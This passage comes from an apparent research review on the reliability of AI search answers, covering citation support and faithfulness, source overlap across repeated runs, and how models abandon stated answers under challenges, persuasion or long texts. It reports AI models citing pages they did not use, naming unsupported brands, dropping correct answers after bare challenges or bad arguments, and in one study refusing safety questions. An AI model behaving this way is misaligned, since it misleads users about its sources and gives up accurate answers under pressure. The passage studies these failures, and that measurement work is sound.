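The "before" and "after" figures may also describe different kinds of link. The earlier collection contained every link the search tools returned, an average of 46 per question for GPT-5.1, whereas the checked answers contained 11. If the "before" rates come from that collection, part of the improvement may come from citing fewer pages.

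A model also has to act on the tool's results. The smaller gpt-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. Of the model's final links, 7.5% did not work.

### Whether the page supports the claim

A working link may lead to a page with no information about the claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, which examines the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and obtained 7,583 summaries. A language model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages.

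It judged 89.0% of the claims consistent with the pages and 11.0% inconsistent. The inconsistent claims were of three kinds:

- For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page that the researchers could read addressed the point. One summary said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, but none of its sources mentioned AXS.
- Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. A summary had the Artemis II spacecraft orbiting the Moon, while its sources said that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
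- For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 of the model's verdicts, so those verdicts are probably reliable. The choice of pages matters more, because the researchers checked each claim against all the pages a summary cited. A claim could therefore pass even if the link beside it led to the wrong page, which makes the 11.0% too low as a measure of errors in individual citations. But the researchers also excluded social media and video sites, although YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone accounted for 13% of the citations. Some claims that seemed unsupported may have come from those sites.

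The trending searches were also mostly about sport and entertainment, so results may differ for medical or legal questions. The credibility of the cited sites had little bearing on how many claims lacked support, so citing more credible sites would not by itself solve the problem.

Older systems seem to have done worse. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four AI search engines and found, as quoted by Rao and colleagues, that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Fully supporting a whole sentence is harder than supporting a single claim, so the gap between 51.5% and 89.0% overstates the improvement.

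A support score also depends on how the tester counts dead links. Suppose 10% of a system's citations lead nowhere and 90% of the others support their claims. The score is 90% if the tester skips the dead links, but a reader who follows every link finds support only 81% of the time.

A model can retrieve every page it cites and still make statements that come from none of them. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT named a brand the question had not mentioned, no cited page named that brand in 46% of cases. This figure may be too high, because they could not analyse about a third of the cited pages in their main collection. But they also asked the model for recommendations without search. Among brands with the same support from cited pages, the odds that ChatGPT named a brand were 5.8 times as high if the model had recommended it from memory.

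### Whether the model used the page

A citation can fully support a claim and still be unfaithful if the model attached it to an answer it already had. Wallat and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations post-rationalized. Rao and colleagues report that this applied to up to 57% of citations, which is a maximum rather than an average across systems.

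Reading the cited page can't show whether the model took its answer from it, so a tester has to remove or alter the page and ask the question again. Removal is the weaker test. If a model says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 both with and without a page about the bridge, it may have ignored the page, or it may have read the date there the first time and remembered it the second. Changing the date on the page to 1934 separates these cases, since a model that takes the date from the page should now answer 1934.

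Let d be the original document, d′ the altered one and y′ the answer that only d′ supports. The effect of the document on the answer is

E = p(y′ | x, d′) − p(y′ | x, d)

where x is the question. If the model answers 1934 in 70% of runs with the altered page and never with the original, E is 0.7. The second term removes answers that would have occurred anyway through run-to-run variation.

The olanzapine question from ClashEval was a test of this kind. GPT-4o followed the page when the altered dose was plausible, so a citation to the page would have been faithful. But it rejected a tenfold dose, so a model's failure to follow an altered page doesn't prove that it ignored the original. Tests should therefore use small, plausible changes.

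Chen and Koudas gave gpt-5.4-nano a question and descriptions of five products, with the brand names either visible or masked, and asked for the best three. Showing the names changed each product's chance of selection 2.1 times as much as repeating an identical prompt did. When told that the names were random, the model put the same description in its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. An answer that recommends a product and links to a page about it may therefore depend heavily on what the model already associates with the brand.

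The order in which sources appear can also affect which ones a model cites. When Chen and Koudas showed the same eight sources in different orders, gpt-5.4-nano cited a source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite showed no such preference. If several pages contain the same fact, a model may cite one of them because it came first.

### Fine-tuning a model to cite

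Training can improve how a model cites supplied documents, and Rao and colleagues summarise three methods. Aly and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model using a second model that checks whether the text agrees with its sources. Citation F1, which combines how many statements are supported with how many citations support them, was 34 points higher than with examples in the prompt. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models to find their own unsupported statements and search for more evidence, and support for statements rose by 16 to 37 points over prompting. Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers with a citation for each sentence, and it reached an F1 of 72.0, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o.

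The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the two models differ in size and original data, among other things. Comparisons between successive commercial versions have the same problem. In Naser's audit, the fabrication rate fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Haiku 4.5. Nobody outside the companies can say which change in training was responsible. A tester would have to compare the same model before and after fine-tuning to isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

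Such a test should treat references from memory separately. A paper's authors and year are facts stored in the weights, so fine-tuning on unrelated new facts might damage them as it damages other knowledge. Retesting the model on a fixed list of real papers that it described correctly before fine-tuning would reveal any loss. The three methods above provide little evidence of such loss, since they work with documents known to exist.

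Citation scores also reward a model for citing documents that support its claims, whether or not it used them to reach its answer. A model could raise its score by reading the documents more carefully, or by getting better at finding a matching document for an answer it had already formed. A program that compares claims with pages can't distinguish the two, so the test before and after training also needs altered documents.

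## Whether the same question brings the same sources

A search-based model may cite real pages that support its claims, then cite different pages when someone asks the same question again. Most studies measure this with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of sources that two answers share divided by the number of distinct sources in both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two answers cite six sources each and have three in common. Together they cite nine distinct sources, so the overlap is 3/9, or 0.33. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

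The score is easy to misread because an overlap of 0.33 here means that half of each answer's sources recur. For lists of equal length, the share that recurs is 2J / (1 + J), where J is the overlap. An overlap of 0.35 between consecutive days therefore means that about half of each day's sources return the next day, if the lists are equally long. Schulte and colleagues take it to mean that about 65% of sources change overnight. Unequal lengths also lower the score. If one answer cites five pages and another cites the same five plus five more, the overlap is 0.5.

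### Pages, websites and names

The score also depends on whether sources are counted by page or by website. Suppose each answer cites six pages from six different websites, and one of the three unshared pages in each answer comes from the same newspaper. The overlap is still 0.33 by page, but 4/8, or 0.5, by website. Counting by website can also lower the score. If the three shared pages all come from one website and the other six pages come from six other websites, the overlap is 1/7, or 0.14.

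Some studies instead count named entities, such as companies, products or people. Entity overlap indicates whether two answers discuss the same things, regardless of which pages they cite.

### Where the variation enters

A search-based system usually rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries, retrieves candidate pages, selects some to cite and writes the answer. Each step can vary, and a difference in one carries over to the next.

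Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, observed the first three steps in the data that the ChatGPT website sends to a user's browser. They asked GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant 80 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, 20 times each. None of the search queries they could see matched the user's question exactly.

The candidate pages changed a great deal between runs of the same question. The average overlap between two runs was 0.30 by page and 0.41 by website for GPT-5.3, and 0.29 and 0.40 for GPT-5.5. The overlap in entities named in the pages' titles and search extracts was almost the same as the overlap by website (0.42 and 0.40). Over 20 runs, GPT-5.5 retrieved an average of 132 different pages per question. About 45% of them appeared in only one run, and 8% appeared in at least 14.

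These overlap figures cover the pages ChatGPT retrieved, most of which it did not cite. The overlap of its final citations could be higher or lower. Two runs that retrieve the same 20 pages and each cite six at random share about two citations, an overlap of about 0.2, but if both cite the same six pages, the overlap is 1 even when all the other retrieved pages differ. Jiang and colleagues found a mild tendency for cited pages to reappear across runs more than uncited ones. For a cited and an uncited page picked at random from a GPT-5.5 run, the cited one had appeared in more of the other runs about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

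Repeating a search query doesn't guarantee the same candidate sources either. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the training of a deep research model, reports that a search engine returned noticeably different results for the same query within a short interval.

The writing step seems to add variation of its own. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) compared the items that answers listed, such as board games or robot vacuum cleaners. They used rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical lists and gives most weight to the top places. Pairs of ChatGPT answers with the same search query averaged 0.82 when they cited the same websites and 0.77 when they cited different ones, so citing the same websites made little difference. Some of the remaining variation may still come from retrieval, because two answers can cite different pages of one website and ChatGPT doesn't show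 everything it retrieves.

Work on deep research agents has begun to treat these kinds of variation separately. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a chain of decisions about what information to acquire, and models the variation in the agent's answers, findings and citations, according to a summary in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (Pykälä and Kaski, 2026).

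A tester who controls the search can separate retrieval from the later steps by saving the documents from several runs and generating several answers from each set. Let y be 1 if an answer names a certain brand and 0 if it doesn't, and let D be the set of documents. Then

Var(y) = Var(E[y | D]) + E[Var(y | D)]

The variance in whether an answer names a brand can be split into variation between document sets and variation between answers written from the same set. Suppose the model names the brand in 80% of its answers when given half of the sets, and in 20% when given the other half. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 (36%) comes from retrieval and 0.16 from variation between answers written from the same set. Users of a commercial search product can't run this test because they can't choose the documents it retrieves.

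### Changes between versions of ChatGPT

Jiang and colleagues also collected smaller samples from GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The table gives averages per answer, except for the third column, which shows a share of answers.

| Version | Search queries | Answers with more than one round of search | Main candidate pages | Cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 17% | 39 | 5.9 |
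| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 6% | 19 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 71% | 74 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 4% | 23 | 6.5 |

The models differed far more in how much they searched than in how many pages they cited. GPT-5.4 Thinking retrieved nearly four times as many main candidates as GPT-5.3 but cited only 1.4 times as many pages.

The search language also changed. For questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2 searched in both Chinese and English in 97% of runs, while GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 searched only in English in about two-thirds. A Chinese user's question therefore probably led to a different part of the web after the update. A page's position in the search results also predicted citation better in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.3.

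The researchers point out that none of these differences isolates the effect of a model update. GPT-5.2 answered only 32 questions and GPT-5.4 only 30, because OpenAI retired both models before data collection ended. GPT-5.4 also ran in a mode that reasons before answering. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 answered the same 80 questions, but the web and the search system could have changed during data collection, which lasted from March to July 2026.

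Testing a model through OpenAI's API is a poor substitute for testing the ChatGPT website. Over 20 runs per question, GPT-5.5 accessed through the API cited only 13% of the pages that ChatGPT had cited at least once. Run-to-run variation explains some of this gap, since a second set of 20 ChatGPT runs would also miss many pages, but the study didn't include a second set, so we don't know how much.

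### Repeated questions to search engines

Other researchers have compared the finished answers of several engines. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent 200 queries on each of three consumer subjects to Gemini, SearchGPT and Perplexity every day for nine days. Schulte and colleagues repeated 32 German prompts up to ten times on each of four engines. In *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) compared the answers that 15 commercial prompts produced on consecutive days. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues ran 200 prompts 50 times on each of three engines, for users in Germany and the United States, and usually finished each set of 50 within minutes.

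| Study | Date and time between runs | What had to match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sielinski | February 2026, one to eight days | Cited websites | Gemini 0.29–0.31, SearchGPT 0.33–0.40, Perplexity 0.50 |
| Schulte and colleagues | March 2026, up to 24 hours | Cited sources | ChatGPT 0.23, Perplexity 0.28, Google AI Mode 0.32, Gemini 0.51 |
| Tannenbaum | June 2026, one day | Cited pages | 0.33 across ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity |
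| Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | July 2026, minutes | Items listed in the answer | ChatGPT 0.63, Gemini 0.60, Perplexity 0.57 |

Gemini was the least consistent engine in February and the most consistent in March. Perplexity went from first to third. The February and March studies used different questions and languages, and the products may have changed between them, so neither ranking is strong evidence of how consistent the engines are in general.

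The stability of the source list seems to depend more on the question than on the engine. In the July data, differences between individual prompts accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in stability, while topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5%. Prompts with objective answers gave more stable lists than subjective prompts did. Prompts written by the researchers also gave more stable lists than those from public datasets, so a test that uses only invented questions may overstate stability.

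Schulte and colleagues found a source overlap of 0.32 to 0.43 within a day and 0.34 to 0.42 between consecutive days, depending on the subject. But the brands named in the answers overlapped less within a day (0.33 to 0.48) than between days (0.45 to 0.59). The passage of time can't explain that, so the two collections must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the share of answers from each engine. The close match between the two source ranges may therefore be partly coincidence.

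Changes build up over longer periods. Sielinski ranked the websites that Gemini cited in answers about bird feeders and compared the rankings from different days, using a correlation that is 1 when the order is the same. The correlation averaged 0.87 between consecutive days but was 0.69 between the first day and the ninth.

Perfect overlap can result from caching or reused data rather than stable sourcing. Tannenbaum found that his data for 4 June and 5 June were identical for every prompt and engine. He could not rule out either cause, so he left that comparison out.

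Switching engines changes the sources far more than repeating the question does. In the same study, two engines' answers to the same prompt had an average page overlap of 0.008, and 85% of pairs shared no page. The content can differ just as sharply. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, Kambala came first in every answer from ChatGPT and Gemini. Perplexity's three sports were the same in every run and did not include Kambala.

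### Deep research reports

Pykälä and Kaski gave Google's deep research system the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times on 27 April 2026. The reports had a median length of about 5,300 words, with 162 distinct named entities and 79 distinct web addresses. The median overlap between pairs of reports was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for addresses.

Two reports of typical length would share about 35 entities out of 162, and one or two addresses out of 79. Two random draws of 79 pages from a pool of three or four thousand would share about as many pages. The median pair of reports shared four out of 678 combinations of an entity and the address beside it.

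Agreement between reports was highest for geopolitical actors, such as countries, and known hacking groups. It was close to zero for security products and techniques. There are far fewer well-known hacking groups than security products, so two reports are more likely to name the same groups. New entities kept appearing at a nearly constant rate up to the tenth report, so ten runs fell far short of covering what the system might mention.

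The test put one question to one system, and the figures may be very different for other questions or systems. The test can't separate changes in retrieval from changes in writing. It also relied on a language model to extract the entities and merge different names for the same thing, and the researchers did not fully check that step.

### When the sources change but the claim does not

An answer can be reliable even when there is little overlap between the sources cited each time. Thousands of pages give 1932 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and a search may return any of them. High overlap could even be a worse sign than low overlap, if the same page keeps appearing because no other page on the web makes the claim.

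If an answer stays the same while its sources change, the sources may all agree, or the model may not have relied on the pages it cites. Overlap scores can't distinguish these cases. A tester can first check whether runs with different answers share fewer sources than runs with the same answer, as they should if the answer depends on the sources. Something else could cause both the sources and the answers to differ, so the tester should then give the model the documents from one run, followed by those from another, and collect several answers with each set. When the documents all agree, altering the claim in them, as in a test of citation faithfulness, shows whether the model relies on them.

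Anyone who needs to check an answer later should save the cited pages at the time, because asking again may not bring them back.

### How many runs a before-and-after comparison needs

Suppose that answers from an old and a new version of a search product have an average source overlap of 0.30, while the old version overlaps with itself by 0.40 and the new one by 0.36. As with flip rates, a comparison has to use both baselines, and the measure that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues use for engines does so:

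change = ½(J_old,old + J_new,new) − J_old,new

Here it is 0.38 − 0.30, or 0.08. It needs at least two runs of each question on each version.

To find out whether an update changed how often the product cites one particular source, a tester needs many more. If p and q are the shares of answers that cite the source before and after the update, the number of runs per version is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

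for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A fall from 50% to 30% requires about 90 runs per version, and a fall from 75% to 25% about 12. The runs can be spread over several questions if the tester wants only the average change.

Schulte and colleagues recommend running each prompt at least seven times to track brands and eight times to track sources. They report a 95% margin of error for the share of answers that name a brand of ±15.8 percentage points with seven runs and ±12.1 with eight. A margin normally shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an eighth run should reduce it only to ±14.8. The larger drop suggests that they repeatedly drew seven or eight runs from the same ten without replacement, so the samples shared most of their runs. Correcting for this gives a margin of about ±27 points for eight runs, which is enough to detect only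 very large changes.

Identifying the item an engine most often puts first is even harder when two items are close. In the July data, eight runs nearly always identified the leader when it was at least 40 points ahead. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it 51% of the time, and 25 runs did so 60% of the time.

Sielinski found that estimating a website's share of all citations on a subject with a 95% interval five percentage points wide took 40 to 50 queries on Gemini, about 100 on Perplexity and at least 150 on SearchGPT. If the intervals before and after an update are both that wide, the margin of error on the difference is about ±3.5 points. He advised fixing the number of queries in advance, because SearchGPT's interval sometimes narrowed and then widened again. In a later paper, *From Stochastic to Stable* (2026), he instead proposed stopping collection once the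 ranking of websites has levelled off and the differences between established sites exceed the uncertainty in their shares. That rule suits a ranking at one time, but a before-and-after test also has to allow for ordinary changes between the two periods.

Running more queries on a single day would not solve that problem. On the first day of the February study, National Geographic received 3.2% of Gemini's citations on bird feeders, with an interval from 2.4% to 4.2%. Its share averaged 0.5% over the nine days. A company that changed its website that evening and measured again the next morning could have mistaken the drop for an effect of the change. The measurements before and after a change should therefore each cover several days, and the tester should check which model produced each answer. In the data collected by Jiang and colleagues, two ChatGPT sessions switched to a different model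 without notice, after 14 and 16 runs.

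## How conversation and wording move a model's stated beliefs

When researchers repeat a question to a search engine, each run starts a new conversation. Within a single conversation, the model's earlier answers and the user's replies stay in the context and can affect what it answers next. Suppose a model has answered that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. Four kinds of text could lead it to give another year:

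| Influence | Example | When a new answer is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "In which year did the bridge open to traffic?" | Only if the new wording asks something different |
| Bare challenge | "Are you sure?" | If rechecking turns up an error |
| Argument | "A photograph of the opening is dated 1930" | If this evidence is stronger than the evidence for 1932 |
| Reading | A long history of Sydney that the model has to summarise | If the text contains good information about the date |

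Most of the studies below do not give the model a retrieved document that contradicts it, and many concern moral and political opinions, which have no agreed right answer.

### Rewording the question

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, had a model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, including requests for code, stories and calculations. A second model, Qwen-plus, answered all 132,000 prompts, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores across their eleven wordings also had more consistent scores. The standard deviation of an instruction's scores accounted for 70% of the variance in the averages, and the researchers call this relationship a scaling law.

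Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because occasional failures both lower the average and increase the spread. If eleven answers all score 90, the average is 90 and the standard deviation is zero. Changing one of those scores to 20 lowers the average to 84 and raises the standard deviation to 20. Scores close to 100 also have little room to vary.

The study also provides little evidence about stated facts, because it measured the overall quality of answers. Some prompt variants had typos or paragraphs of irrelevant background, and others had vague conditions that may have changed the task. The researchers don't describe repeating any prompt unchanged, so the spread includes run-to-run variation.

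More specific prompts gave more consistent scores. For programming tasks, adding technical terms and explicit instructions cut the standard deviation from 13.0 to 7.7 and raised the average score from 77 to 83. For medical questions, the standard deviation halved, but the average score fell from 83.5 to 81.5. Some of the consistency comes from narrowing the task. In one example, the researchers replaced a request for a function that sorts a list with a request for a particular sorting algorithm.

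The evidence is more direct for facts in Gekhman and colleagues' MaybeKnown category, though they varied the examples before the question, not the question itself.

### A challenge without evidence

"You are wrong" can be weak evidence of an error, since users probably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer was right is

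0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 60%

so the model should usually keep its answer. If it is right only 70% of the time, the chance falls to 28%, and it has good reason to reconsider. In most experiments the software objects to every answer, right or wrong, so the objection carries no information. A model that hasn't been told this can't know it.

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested models by asking multiple-choice questions and then repeating the same short reply nine times. The table shows first-turn accuracy on about 3,000 mathematics problems and the lowest accuracy on any later turn.

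| Repeated reply | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

Choosing the worst turn slightly exaggerates the declines. In a control with 500 of the problems, the researchers repeated the question to Gemini without challenging its answer, and its accuracy varied by 0.2% to 2.8%. The drops after "Think again" and "You are wrong" are much larger, but the 5-point drop after "Are you sure?" is harder to distinguish from this variation.

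He and colleagues describe the changes with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. Let a_t be the accuracy at turn t, p_TF the probability that a right answer becomes wrong on the next turn, and p_FT the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. Then

a_{t+1} = (1 − p_TF) · a_t + p_FT · (1 − a_t)

and accuracy eventually settles at p_FT / (p_TF + p_FT), whatever its starting value. If 10% of right answers become wrong each turn and 5% of wrong answers become right, it settles at one third.

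The chain reproduced the accuracies over ten turns fairly well, but the long-run values are extrapolations. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", the predicted long-run accuracy is 25.8%, a fall of 15.6 points, although the largest fall in ten turns was 5 points. The formula also assumes constant probabilities, but a model that has kept its answer through nine challenges may be less likely to change it after the tenth.

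A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has corrected itself. On a very difficult set of questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose roughly 2 points from about 10%. With five options per question, switching answers at random would by itself raise accuracy from 10% towards 20%.

When the researchers added a reworded question to each challenge, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 50.0% under "You are wrong", and GPT-4o's fell from 89.5% to 84.1% on a general knowledge test. These tests can't isolate the effect of rewording, because every reworded question came with a challenge. Gemini's average predicted long-run loss was 4 points with the combined prompts, compared with 12 with the challenges alone.

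Newer tests separate the possible causes better. *Certainty robustness* (2026) counts right answers that a model keeps or abandons separately from wrong answers that it corrects or repeats. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) tests 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and keeps each model's first answer fixed while varying the challenge, so differences between a model's replies can't come from different first answers. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses several kinds of pressure, from contradiction to repeated insistence. It also includes neutral requests, such as asking the model to reply "finished", which can show whether an extra turn alone has an effect.

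### Arguments for a wrong answer

A user who gives reasons has more influence. In *Who Flips?* (2026), researchers had a model write an argument for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. They then asked the question in a new session and, if the answer was correct, replied with that argument. Seven leading models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers.

Longer arguments were no more effective on average, though they worked better on some models and worse on others. Telling a model that the argument was its own raised the rate for every model, by 7 points on average. Which model was challenged mattered much more than which model wrote the argument.

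Every change of answer in this test was a mistake, because the researchers challenged only right answers and argued only for wrong ones. The results show how well a model resists bad arguments but not whether it accepts good ones.

### Debate and persuasion

Geng and colleagues studied questions without an agreed answer. Their experiments have three stages:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It debates with another model, listens to persuasion, reads a text or does research on the web.
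3. It answers the same question again, with everything from the second stage still in its context.

The researchers measured the answers in two ways. In the binary test, the model chose between a supporting and an opposing statement, and they counted how often its choice changed. In the other test it rated its agreement from 0 to 100, and they calculated

shift = s × (rating after − rating before)

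where s is +1 if the first rating was below 50 and −1 if it was above. A positive shift is therefore a move away from the side the model started on.

They also measured behaviour, in some tests by asking the model what it would do in a situation and in others by having it act through software tools. In one task, the model could approve or deny an applicant at a border checkpoint, and a judge model counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls. But the applicant in that example had no documents, so the model may only have been following the rules, and actions like this are an imperfect sign of political opinion.

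For the debate and persuasion tests, the researchers chose 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions on which the models disagreed. Each conversation lasted up to ten rounds. In a debate, each model argued for its own side using any technique. In the persuasion tests, one model had to use a set technique, such as presenting facts, appealing to values or citing respected people. The table shows how often the binary choice changed, along with the results of the reading and research tests described below.

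| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |

Presenting facts was the most effective technique against GPT-5 in the binary test, but appeals to values moved its ratings furthest (35.6 points, compared with 29.4 for facts). The difference between GPT-5 and Claude is partly due to the safety questions, which Claude often refused to answer. Its refusals tended to persuade the other model that the request was harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes may have been towards caution.

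Geng and colleagues found that the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed early in the conversation and then levelled off, while the models' behaviour changed more as the conversation went on. They found this pattern with two techniques, over two to ten rounds. Checking a model's opinions after a long conversation could therefore miss a later change in its behaviour.

### Reading and research

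In the reading test, the model had to summarise a text of up to 80,000 words and then answer 51 questions about policies such as gun control and rent control. Nobody tried to persuade it. The researchers used 14 works and classed half as conservative and half as progressive. Many of these works contain arguments about policy, so some change in the model's answers could be reasonable, but a careful reader would allow for having read only one side.

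Grok 4 changed the most, switching sides on 51% of the questions after reading *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative policy programme, and its ratings moved by an average of 56 points. Conservative texts changed answers more than progressive ones, probably because the models began with mostly progressive answers and had more room to move the other way. Longer extracts from conservative texts generally had larger effects, while any effect of progressive texts appeared early.

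The researchers tested which passages changed the answers by blanking out the sentences most closely related to each question. In a smaller test with ten questions and three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full texts, and also 90% when the 200 most relevant sentences were blanked out. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers after reading only the 50 most relevant sentences, so for this model either the relevant passages or the rest of the text was enough to produce the effect.

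Web research changed stated beliefs less than reading did. Much less of each text reached the context, because the research agent kept mostly short excerpts and summaries. The researchers attribute this to copyright restrictions set by the models' providers.

### How much of the shift is run-to-run variation

Geng and colleagues compared the shifts with zero. They describe no control in which a model answered the same question twice with nothing in between, so their percentages include run-to-run variation.

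When a question has two options, an unchanged model's answers can't differ from each other more than 50% of the time on average. GPT-5's rate of 72.7% after persuasion is well above that limit, so persuasion must have had an effect. Its rate of 54.7% after debate is only slightly above the limit, and GPT-OSS-120B's rates of about 24% could in principle come entirely from random variation. GPT-OSS-120B's rate also barely differed between persuasion techniques.

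GPT-5 changed between 0% and 4% of its political answers after researching each of the 14 works. This indirect baseline implies that its ordinary variation on these questions is small, so the 31% of answers that changed after it read *Mandate for Leadership* reflect a real shift.

The behavioural results are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its action in 18% to 33% of scenarios whatever it had read or researched, as one would expect if most of the changes were ordinary variation. The persuasion technique used also made no detectable difference to behaviour. But variation alone wouldn't explain why behaviour changed more in longer conversations.

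The two measures of opinion can also give different results. After reading progressive texts, Grok 4 switched sides on 14% to 28% of the questions, yet its average shift on the 0 to 100 scale was close to zero. Run-to-run variation could explain part of this. A real change could also cancel out in the average, because the formula counts a move toward progressive views as positive on questions where the model started out conservative and negative where it started out progressive.

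### Whether drift accumulates or settles

If each exchange moves a model a little further, its answers should keep changing for as long as the conversation lasts. The results for longer reading and for behaviour point this way. Dongre and colleagues argue instead that drift settles at a bounded level. At each turn t they compare the next-token probabilities of the tested model, q_t, with those of a reference model, p_t, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

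D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) · log(q_t(y) / p_t(y))

The sum runs over the possible tokens y, and both models receive the same conversation. In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pressed for a more conversational style. Another task simulated customers of shops and airlines. These tasks test whether a model keeps following its instructions, and its adherence to instructions may not change in the same way as its opinions.

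The researchers then fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b · D_t

A negative b means high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, so the divergence should settle at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so the divergence should settle at about 14.8.

This result is weaker evidence of a restoring force than it seems. When b is −1, the formula reduces to D_{t+1} = a, so the next value doesn't depend on the present one. Independent random fluctuations around a constant level would give the same slope, even if nothing pulled the model back. The fits still suggest that divergence didn't grow steadily, but the rewriting task lasted only eight turns.

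Dongre and colleagues also found that reminding a model of its goal lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% in the customer simulations. In the rewriting task, the estimated level with reminders fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version. The slope for the 8B model with reminders was −2.44. Taken literally, that means each deviation would return 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the divergence would never settle.

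It is hard to tell from a short conversation whether drift slows as it approaches a ceiling or continues at a steady rate. If drift closes 5% of the remaining distance to the ceiling each turn, it covers 34% of the original distance after eight turns, while steady drift that starts at the same rate covers 40%. After 50 turns, the figures are 92% and 250%.

A better test would therefore run for at least 50 turns, collect repeated answers at many points, and compare them with the model's answers at the start. It would also need a measure that can keep rising, because the share of changed answers can't exceed 100% and must eventually level off. The most direct test of a restoring force would give the same long, neutral conversation to two copies of a model, only one of which had just been through heavy persuasion. Their answers should converge if the force exists and remain different if drift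 simply accumulates.

### Separating evidence from pressure

A model that never changes its answers would show no drift, but it would also ignore good evidence. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, propose a score that takes account of both, the Evidence Sensitivity Index:

ESI = (update rate with new evidence) − (update rate without new evidence)

The score runs from −1 to +1. A model scores 0.45 if it changes its answer in 70% of conversations with new evidence and 25% of those without.

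The researchers applied it to 2,400 scripted histories of users whose opinions on health, politics and other subjects developed over 10 to 50 conversations. Seven models from 2024 read each conversation and estimated what the user believed. When they also had access to related earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o scored 0.42 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.19.

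These scores measure how well a model tracks a user's opinions, not how stable its own are. Myakala and colleagues also conclude that models gradually push users towards new views, but their experiment can't show this because the models only read conversations that were already written. Their separate score for resisting drift is also flawed. It uses conversations where the user's opinion should have stayed the same, and compares the direction of the model's estimated change with that of the user's actual change. If the actual change is exactly zero, every model gets a perfect score.

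The index would be more informative if researchers applied it to a model's own answers. Run-to-run variation raises both update rates by a similar amount, so subtracting one from the other removes much of it. Researchers should still report the two rates separately, because rates of 50% and 5% also give an index of 0.45. The original index counts any sufficiently large change as an update, so a test would also need to check that the answer moved in the direction the evidence supports. The test would have to include both good evidence against wrong answers and bad arguments against right ones, as tests of knowledge conflict do.

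## What a model says when asked which model it is

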